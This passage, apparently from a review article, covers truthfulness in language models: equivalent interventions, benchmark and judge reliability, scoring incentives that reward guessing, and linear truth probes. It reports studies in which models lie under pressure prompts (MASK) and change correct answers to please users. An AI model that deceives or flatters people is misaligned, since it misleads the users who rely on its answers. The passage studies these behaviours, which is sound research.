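| ITI during a run; edited biases | exact, apart from rounding | the shift applies at every position, including the prompt |
| Shift of the final state; offset to the logits | exact | the shift comes after the last normalisation; most offsets have no matching shift |
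| Fine-tuning; input-dependent activation shift | exact | the unembedding stays the same, and someone computes the shift from the tuned model |
| Small change to MLP weights; steering around the MLP | approximate | both changes are small, and the shift suits the input |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning; reweighted sampling | exact at the optimum | real training only approaches the optimum |
| Direct tuning; proxy-tuning | approximate | the small model's training must carry over to the large one |

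Suppose a company updates a model behind a web interface, and the model's TruthfulQA score rises. What could an outsider with access to both versions find out?

Asking more questions would help rule out simple changes. If the company had added a fixed amount to some tokens' final scores, the log-odds between "Canberra" and "Sydney" would shift by the same amount on every question, including those about the capital and the Opera House. If the shifts differ, the change was not a fixed offset, but it could still be one of many others, including a fixed steering vector. ITI adds constant vectors in the middle of the network, and the layers above turn them into different logit changes for different questions.

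Repeated sampling can reveal some changes that a single greedy answer hides. If an update raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.27 to 0.45 but "Sydney" remains more probable, greedy decoding still outputs "Sydney" and a benchmark that uses it records no progress. A hundred samples from each version would probably reveal the difference, since each estimated probability would be accurate to within about 0.1. Samples can also show that answers have become more or less varied, but either a temperature change or a weight change could be responsible. Doubling every entry of the unembedding matrix has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which divides every logit by 0.5. Rules that forbid all but the most probable tokens are harder to imitate by changing the weights, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. With enough scaling, though, the tokens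 a rule would forbid can become so improbable that no realistic number of samples would show the difference.

Access to the logits is more informative, provided they are recorded before the decoding rule acts on them. If the answers changed but these logits stayed the same for the same text, the change was in decoding. If the logits changed, decoding cannot be the whole explanation. An outsider would have to trust the company that the logits are unaltered, since an interface could add an offset and return the result as the network's own output.

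With the full logits for the whole vocabulary, a tester could sometimes rule out a shift of the final state. Such a shift can only change the logits in combinations that the unembedding matrix permits, and a bias on a single token usually falls outside them. The tester still couldn't distinguish a bias from a decoding offset if the company applied the offset before returning the logits.

ITI and the edited biases that replace it produce the same logits on every input, so telling them apart requires comparing the model's stored weights with the original ones. That comparison would show which form of the intervention the company had installed, but not why the original model had answered "Sydney".

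## How far can a gain on a truthfulness benchmark be trusted?

ITI and layer-contrast decoding each raised the score of LLaMA-7B by 13 or 14 points. LLaMA-7B is a 2023 base model (one trained only to continue text), and without these methods it gave true and informative answers to fewer than a third of the TruthfulQA questions. Models trained to follow instructions now start much higher. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) measured 61% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested whether such methods still help. Most of the apparent gains disappeared under stricter testing, and a gain that comes only from how the test was run can't show where truthfulness is located in the model.

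### Fifteen methods under six controls

Sun tested 15 methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, HaluEval QA (a test of invented answers) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). Despite the title, the methods covered every level. ITI changes activations, LoRA changes weights, and chain-of-thought prompting changes the prompt by asking the model to write out its reasoning first.

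The six controls were:

- training the learned methods on 512 HaluEval examples, so that none had seen a TruthfulQA question;
- marking answers with two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, and with three wordings of the judge's instructions;
- comparing every method with simple changes to the sampling settings, which cost nothing;
- repeating comparisons on answers of similar length, and on answers that weren't refusals;
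- resampling the questions 10,000 times to estimate the margin of error;
- repeating runs with three random seeds, which moved scores by about 1.3 points.

The table gives some of the TruthfulQA results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the share of answers that the judge marked both true and informative.

| Method | Level | Questions | Greedy decoding (%) | With the method (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
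| Temperature 0.3 | decoding | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| Learned logit adapter | decoding | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| Layer-contrast decoding, best of 7 settings | decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 58.0 | −1.0 |
| ITI, best setting | activations | 100 | 59.0 | 56.0 | −3.0 |
| LoRA | weights | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 |
| Self-critique | prompt | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |
| Chain of thought | prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |

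The learned adapter, a small network that adjusts the logits at each step, seemed to gain 7.5 points when its training data included about 27% of the TruthfulQA questions. Trained on HaluEval instead, it gained 1 point on 100 questions and lost 2 on all 817. It did better than greedy decoding on 72 questions and worse on 88, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time (p = .23). This is weak evidence that the adapter does harm, but it doesn't support the original gain. Sun also found that the adapter changed about 15% of the tokens, and that more than half of those changes were to function words such as "the", which is unexpected for a method that corrects facts.

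The choice of judge mattered even more. Llama-3.3-70B with its default instructions scored the adapter 1 point above greedy decoding. The same judge with a detailed rubric scored it 3 points below, and Qwen-235B scored it 21 points below. The greedy answers scored 59%, 83% and 70% respectively. Without human marks for the same answers, we can't say which judge was most accurate.

A model's truth score can rise while its answers become less informative. This happened with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's logits from those of the main model. As Sun raised the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Reporting only the first figure would give a 9-point gain in truthfulness for a model that had mostly become more cautious.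 The 66% at the lowest strength is above greedy decoding's 59% in the main comparison, so either a mild contrast helps or the two runs differed in their questions or judge.

Chain-of-thought prompting was the strongest method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gaining 12 points on TruthfulQA, 19.4 on HaluEval and 5.6 on TriviaQA. A concise version scored 75% on TruthfulQA with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones, so length doesn't explain the gain. The method isn't purely a decoding change, because the model computes its answer from the reasoning it has already written. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, it lost 0.6 points on TruthfulQA while gaining 29.5 on HaluEval and 16.0 on TriviaQA. The TruthfulQA gain on Llama was also measured on only 200 questions. Self-critique, in which the model criticises and revises its first answer, gained 12.5 points on 200 questions but only 3.1 on all 817,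 and the chain-of-thought gain might shrink too.

### How much weight Sun's study can bear

Sun worked alone and had to reimplement layer-contrast decoding and ITI because the official code does not support Llama-3. If these versions fail, the cause could be the reimplementation rather than the methods.

The small samples are a bigger problem. When two methods answer the same $N$ questions, the smallest true difference that a test would detect four times out of five is roughly

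$$2.8\sqrt{d/N},$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which one method passes and the other fails. For the adapter, $d$ was 160/817, or about 0.2. That gives 4.3 points for 817 questions, 9 points for 200 and 12 for 100. Sun reports a minimum detectable effect of 4.8 points and attaches it to 817 questions in one place and 200 in another; the first fits much better. Most of the methods had only 100 questions. If $d$ was similar for them, the losses of 1 point for layer-contrast decoding and 3 points for ITI are compatible with true gains of 5 points, though probably not with gains of 13.

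Sun's contamination results are inconsistent. Scores rose by 7.5 points when training covered 27% of the test questions, but fell by 1.5 points in a separate experiment with the same overlap. Sun takes the loss as a sign of contamination too, although memorised test answers would normally raise a score. Scores for the four training sets in that experiment differed by only 3 points in total, well within the noise. The study therefore gives good reason to keep test questions out of training, but no usable estimate of how much they inflate a score.

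Sun found no reliable gain from changing decoding, activations or weights in one instruction-tuned model. The study doesn't dispute the original gains on base models, but an explanation that fits LLaMA-7B in 2023 may not apply to the models people use now.

### Refusals, answer style and answer choices

Training can also make a model more cautious. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with equal rewards for answering correctly and for saying it was unsure. Afterwards the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

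Multiplying the shares gives about 18 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with at most 22 before. Wrong answers fell from roughly three in four to about one in four. So the same change in the weights looks like a large gain if one counts wrong answers and a small loss if one counts correct ones. The model had become better at declining questions it would have got wrong, which is useful, but the result doesn't suggest that it could answer more questions correctly.

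The style of an answer can affect a benchmark score as much as its content. *TriEval* (2026), a small test with 60 TruthfulQA questions, required a single letter as the answer. When asked what CERN did in 2012, Claude Haiku correctly replied in a sentence that the answer was A, the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scorer recorded a format failure. In Sun's clearest case, a prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct only to verify its answer, and the score fell from 61% to 8% because the model replied with "yes" or "no". Fine-tuning, steering or a new decoding rule could each fix such a failure without changing what the model represents as true.

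Multiple-choice scoring avoids the judge, but the answer options can contain cues to the correct one. TruthfulQA's MC1 questions have between 2 and 13 options, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) puts the score for random guessing at 22.6%. A guesser who notices patterns can do better. Suppose the options are "You will get arthritis", "Your joints will swell", "Your fingers will weaken" and "Nothing in particular happens". The first three are versions of one misconception, so someone who never saw the question could find the correct answer by picking the odd one out.

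Researchers look for such shortcuts by giving a model the options without the question. Success on this test suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since a capable model might infer the question and then answer it from knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore asks the model to guess the missing question, and flags an item only if models choose the right option and their guessed question doesn't match the real one. TruthfulQA's creators later introduced a two-choice version, which removes the odd-one-out cue because neither of two options can be the odd one. On the older version, a model fine-tuned on labelled answers, or a probe fitted to them, could learn the pattern.

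### Truthfulness scores and general ability

A newer model may score higher on TruthfulQA simply because it is better at most things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing* with 26 chat models. They took each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks. The researchers then compared the models' rankings on this sum and on MC1.

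TruthfulQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with a composite of 12 ability benchmarks and 0.83 with the amount of computation used in training. For base models, the correlation with the composite was 0.70. The average correlation between two of the ability benchmarks was 0.675, so TruthfulQA looks much like another test of ability, although a composite is less noisy than a single test, which raises its correlations. Earlier models showed the opposite pattern. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat misconceptions.

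Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. Their result is a reason for caution when comparing different models, because a higher score may only mean that the weights store more facts or that the model reasons better. It applies much less to an experiment like ITI, which compares LLaMA-7B with and without an added vector. Adding the vector involves no extra training computation, so it is harder to attribute the gain to general ability.

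### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because of this. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average, so it scores higher than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday ($p = 1/365$). Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper checked, nine graded answers this way and only one could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same scoring in four others, including MMLU and GSM8K, and notes that the incentive is strongest in multiple choice, where even a model with no knowledge gains by guessing.

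TruthfulQA also rewards guessing, as accuracy does, when the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. The truth score alone rewards a model for declining to answer.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing earns $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a model has a 55% chance of being right about Australia's capital. With $L = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and guessing earns 0.10 points on average. With $L = 3$ the threshold is 75%, and guessing loses 0.80, so the model should abstain.

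OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures per 100 questions, and the last two are scores calculated from those figures using the penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
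| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the other model, but it gives almost three times as many false answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse their ranking. Both models would still have scored higher under these two penalties by declining every question, though neither was told of a penalty before answering.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. The peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests this "open rubric" on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. With no rubric stated, the remedy cut Gemini's accuracy from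 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error subtracted a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. With the rubric stated, it helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

### Replies to the guessing argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument. It claims that a language model can only generate plausible text, so it is always "guessing", and incentives change only the style of its output. But "I don't know" is also generated text, and training can change how often a model produces it. After training that rewarded expressions of uncertainty, Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to declining to answer more than half of the questions in PopQA. The paper may be right about what happens inside the model, but it doesn't show that scoring has no effect on the rate of false answers.

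*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, a model that cannot retrieve the fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. Their test with four models shows that accuracy scoring discourages a remedy. To show that such scoring also caused the models to guess, researchers would need to compare training runs that differ only in how they score abstention.

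Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, questions whether a rise in abstention shows that a model is following a confidence threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that stated how confident a model should be before answering. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 points.

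Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models still barely used the threshold, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so this failure may be specific to smaller models. In either case, an instruction about format can cut false answers sharply while the weights and the decoding rule stay the same. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

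### What researchers and developers report in 2026

Papers still use TruthfulQA in 2026, but they report different scores under its name. Sun reports the share of answers that are both true and informative. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), on rewriting questions to reduce false answers, reports MC1 and warns that judge-based truth labels are not comparable with its own scores for generated answers. *TriEval* asks models to answer the first 60 questions with a letter. A reader can't combine a steering result from one of these papers with a decoding result from another.

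Developers also use short factual questions with checkable answers, as in SimpleQA. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave the separate rates of correct, wrong and declined SimpleQA answers shown above. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues wrote that accuracy was still often the headline figure for SimpleQA, contrary to its creators' intentions. They also described a recent "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The three separate rates are more useful than either score, because readers can compute both from them and see whether a gain came from more correct answers or more refusals.

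### Separating honesty from accuracy

None of these scores shows whether a model that answers falsely represents the true answer. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately by first establishing what a model "believes". The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

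The procedure starts with a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write publicity for a client. The tester then asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition. If the neutral replies agree, they count as the model's belief $B$. The answer under pressure is its statement $S$. The model is accurate if $B$ matches the truth, and it lies if $S \neq B$. In a check of 150 examples, the automatic result agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

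With this method, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally and "Sydney" under pressure is accurate but dishonest. Among the models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, lies ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so the honesty measure is not simply another test of ability.

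Refusals affect this benchmark too. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that always evaded would score 100%. None of the models shown by Ren and colleagues was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so evasions and cases without a clear belief make up at least 27% of the examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

MASK is still a behavioural benchmark, because $B$ is something the model said. Ren and colleagues define belief as a model's consistent answer when it is under no pressure to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that one of the six kinds of pressure prompt has no belief question, because the prompt already supplies the facts. Fine-tuning, steering and a new decoding rule could each make $S$ match $B$, and MASK would record the same improvement. If a model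 represented Canberra as Australia's capital but answered "Sydney" with and without pressure, MASK would wrongly count it as honest but mistaken. Detecting this error would require measuring the model's belief from its activations.

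## Do activations carry a signal of truth when the answer is false?

When a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations may still contain some sign that the answer is false. Researchers look for such a sign with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, and they usually find one. In many models, probes separate true statements from false ones far better than chance, and often better than the model's output probabilities do. Researchers disagree about whether these probes detect truth or something else that separated true from false statements in the training examples, such as familiar wording or popularity.

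### Training and testing a truth probe

Suppose a researcher has 1,500 statements about cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and half are true. She runs each one through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer, usually at the final full stop, because by then attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Each statement now has a vector $x$ of several thousand numbers and a label $y$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.

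A logistic probe turns the vector into a probability,

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-y\log p(x)-(1-y)\log(1-p(x))$. The language model's own weights stay as they were. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction.

A mean-difference probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average vector of the true statements, subtracts the average of the false ones, and scores a new statement by how far it lies along the result:

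$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},\qquad \text{score}(x)=\theta\cdot x.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that mean-difference and logistic probes can find different directions in the same data. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates. Truth moves them by $t(1,0)$, where $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and an unrelated feature, say the fame of the city, moves them by $f(1,1)$. Then $x=(t+f,\;f)$. Fame averages out, so the mean difference is $(2,0)$, the direction in which truth moves the activations. If fame varies widely, the logistic probe settles near $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes $f$ and leaves $t$. This direction separates true from false statements perfectly in the dataset, but it partly reflects how to cancel out fame. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, mean-difference probes transferred to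 new datasets slightly better than logistic ones.

A linear probe trained on 1,500 statements, each with 4,096 activation coordinates, can generally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its results on statements left out of training are informative. Researchers report accuracy or the AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. Good results on held-out statements from the same dataset are still weak evidence that the probe detects truth, because it may have learned a quirk that those statements share. Better tests use other topics and sentence forms, and compare the probe with a classifier given only the words and with the model's own output probabilities.

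### What the early probes found

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. The statements covered six topics, and the probes did well on whichever topic was left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes and tested them on statements with the word "not" added, and the probes often did worse than chance.

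Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ of being true. Training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^{+}+p_i^{-}-1\big)^2+\min\big(p_i^{+},p_i^{-}\big)^2\Big].$$

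The first term penalises a probe that rates both versions true or both false. That term alone would be zero if the probe gave 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises indecision. With $p^{+}=0.9$ and $p^{-}=0.2$ the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. With 0.5 for both it is 0.25, and with 1 and 0 it is 0. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, because otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting the last word.

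Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that they chose each answer equally often, reached 67.2%, and a logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on its activations stayed accurate, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the models, however, so this result rests on one model. CCS was also weak, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only model in the set that generates text the way current language models do. And since the loss does not determine which side means "true", Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored higher, so no result could fall below 50%.

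The best-known figure is the 83.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported for a probe on their best attention head in LLaMA-7B, the 18th in the 14th layer. They split 5,918 labelled TruthfulQA answers at random, training the probes on four-fifths and testing them on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best head's score looks more impressive than it is for three reasons. Because the split was random, almost every test answer has other answers to the same question in the training set. False answers outnumber true ones by 4.1 to 3.2 per question, so a probe that always output "false" would score about 56%. And 83.3% is the highest of 1,024 scores. These reasons probably don't explain the whole gap between 56% and 83%, but the figure is an upper estimate.

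Marks and Tegmark's transfer results are harder to dismiss. They trained probes on LLaMA-13B's activations using only statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean. Every method they tried was at least 92% accurate, although the two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary.

### A gap between judging and answering

Li and colleagues also reported a difference of about 40 points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy in LLaMA-7B, and took it as a sign of how much information the model holds but fails to output. But the two accuracies measure different tasks. Probe accuracy is the share of ready-made answers that the probe correctly sorts into true and false, so random guessing would score 50%. Generation accuracy depends on the model producing an acceptable answer in its own words, and random guessing would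 score close to zero.

A gap of this size can appear even when both scores draw on the same information. Suppose a scorer rates every possible answer, the ratings of true and false answers form bell curves of equal width, and the best cut-off between them sorts 83% of answers correctly. Given one true answer and one false one, the scorer rates the true one higher 91% of the time. With 100 false answers instead of one, the true answer gets the top rating only about 30% of the time, because at least one false answer is likely to get an unusually high rating. The 30% is only an illustration, since real wrong answers are not all equally likely to be rated highly. But it shows that a scorer can classify individual answers well and still often fail to pick the true one from many, even when no information is withheld.

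The probe also had an advantage over the unmodified model because it was trained on more than 4,700 labelled TruthfulQA answers, while the model was given none. A fair comparison would test the probe and the model's outputs on the same candidate answers, as Gekhman and colleagues' ranking measure does, and use questions that neither method was trained on. Ideally, the output-based method would also benefit from labels as much as the probe does.

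In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims (CREAK). On GPT-J, the probe beat the outputs by 0.7 points on BoolQ, 4.5 on SciQ and 20.6 on CREAK. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on correct question-answer pairs and used its outputs. The last column below is calculated from the differences they report.

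| Accuracy on GPT-2 XL (%) | Outputs | Probe | Outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 67.5 |

On two of the three datasets, labelled examples helped more when used to fine-tune the model's output than when used to train a probe. So the CREAK gap may mostly reflect a prompt that the model handled badly before fine-tuning, rather than a large amount of knowledge missing from its answers. Liu and colleagues thought that better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. The table, which covers models from 2019 and 2021, shows that part of a probe's lead comes from its training. It doesn't show that the original activations held no extra information, because fine-tuning may have taught GPT-2 XL something new.

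### Probing a model's own wrong answers

Most of the probes described so far read a model's activations on text it did not write. Marks and Tegmark chose statements simple enough that the model would probably judge them correctly. Success at separating "Zagreb is in Croatia" from "Zagreb is in Japan" is therefore not evidence about what happens when a model answers a question wrongly, and testing that requires probing the model's own mistakes.

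Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answer freely, marked the answers right or wrong, and trained probes to predict which were right. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of a reply. Orgad and colleagues also probed the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and found the signal strongest there, in the middle to later layers. The table gives AUC scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model resolves pronouns without relying on gender stereotypes.

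| What predicts a wrong answer | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

This comparison is much fairer than the 40-point gap because both methods evaluate the same answers. The activations do contain information about the model's errors that these output scores don't capture, though the amount depends on the model and the task. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe beat the same output score by only 0.83 to 0.79.

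The position of the peak matters for the activation explanation because a model computes its activations at the token "Sydney" only after the decoding rule has chosen "Sydney". A signal there may allow a later correction, but it comes too late to prevent the model from choosing that word. The probe is less accurate before the answer begins, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that it then detects the model's general ability to answer the question. Such a signal could indicate that an error is likely without favouring "Canberra" over "Sydney".

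They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error from the activations. Across the four models, the probes were good at recognising questions to which a model gave many different answers, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse, at 0.59 to 0.67, at recognising questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

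Orgad and colleagues tested probes across ten datasets, and most still beat chance on datasets they weren't trained on. But when they subtracted the score that output probabilities alone achieved on each dataset, most of the apparent transfer disappeared, even under a generous scoring rule that counted a fully reversed probe as a success. The remaining transfer was mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several truth signals tied to particular skills rather than a universal one.

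### One truth direction or many?

Marks and Tegmark had already found that the truth direction for statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite.

They suggested that a probe picks up truth together with another feature, one that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Suppose truth lies along $(1,1)$ and the other feature along $(-1,1)$. Among plain statements, the true ones have more of the other feature, so the probe finds $(1,1)+(-1,1)=(0,2)$. Among negated statements, the true ones have less of it, so the probe finds $(1,1)-(-1,1)=(2,0)$. These two directions are perpendicular, although both contain the same truth direction. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the other feature and recovers a multiple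 of $(1,1)$.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes a two-dimensional subspace of a model's activations. One direction marks truth in all statements, and the other marks it in affirmative statements but reverses in negated ones. On this account, the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negated statements because of their training data, and a probe trained on both kinds of statement would avoid the failure.

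Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on those but had an AUC near 0 on the negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had examined, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage of a transition across layers. For simple facts, this supports the idea of a general truth direction, which seems to emerge once the model has processed the "not".

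Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on easier statements did poorly on harder ones. They used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of five cities scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on the lists of five. Sums with several steps gave a similar result. The four models they tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which could account for some of the decline.

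Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two camps in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe's failure to transfer shows only that training on one domain missed the general direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, where the model changes its initial answer after a user who claims to have a PhD prefers another. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

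The joint probe is good evidence that a single direction can work across all these domains. But Ying and colleagues tested it on held-out examples from the domains it was trained on, so it is less informative about new ones. Explaining why a model got an unfamiliar kind of question wrong requires a probe that works outside its training domains, and the sycophancy result suggests that training on plain facts won't always produce one.

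Their study also gives a reason to be careful with claims that two truth directions are "orthogonal". Most of the 8,192 dimensions in their model hardly vary across the data, and differences there have little effect on a probe's verdicts. They therefore measured similarity as

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Since it compares the verdicts themselves, a close relation is partly to be expected, but it does mean that two probes at a wide angle can still agree about most statements.

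The truth direction also changes with context. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction in some layers almost perpendicular to the one for bare statements, and that probes trained on bare statements could fail as a result. They also cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who showed that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's output for that statement.

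In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how context moves the truth vector at each layer of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. The two resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle ones, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In later layers, the angle between them either stayed the same or widened again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Adding a passage also tended to lengthen the vector, which means that true and false completions lay further apart. However, the two completions came from different instructions, to support the statement or to refute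 it, so part of each vector must reflect the instruction. Because the instructions were the same with and without the passage, they could make the two vectors look more alike than the truth signals are.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question whether probes should sort statements into only true and false. A two-class probe has to give every input one of those labels, even when neither makes sense. According to Poulis and colleagues, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead use a probe that has more than two classes and reads many tokens of a statement.

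The evidence favours something between a single universal truth detector and a separate one for each task. One direction in the middle and later layers separates true from false fairly well for short factual statements. It works less well when the model has to count, calculate in several steps or respond to social pressure.

### What a probe may read instead of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection is more basic than the problem with negation. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be widely believed and repeated in textbooks. A probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would therefore pass the same tests as one that detects whether it is true. The difference matters most for imitative falsehoods, where the popular answer is wrong. Training on TruthfulQA separates truth from popularity, but the probe may then learn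 the odd-one-out cue in the benchmark's answer options.

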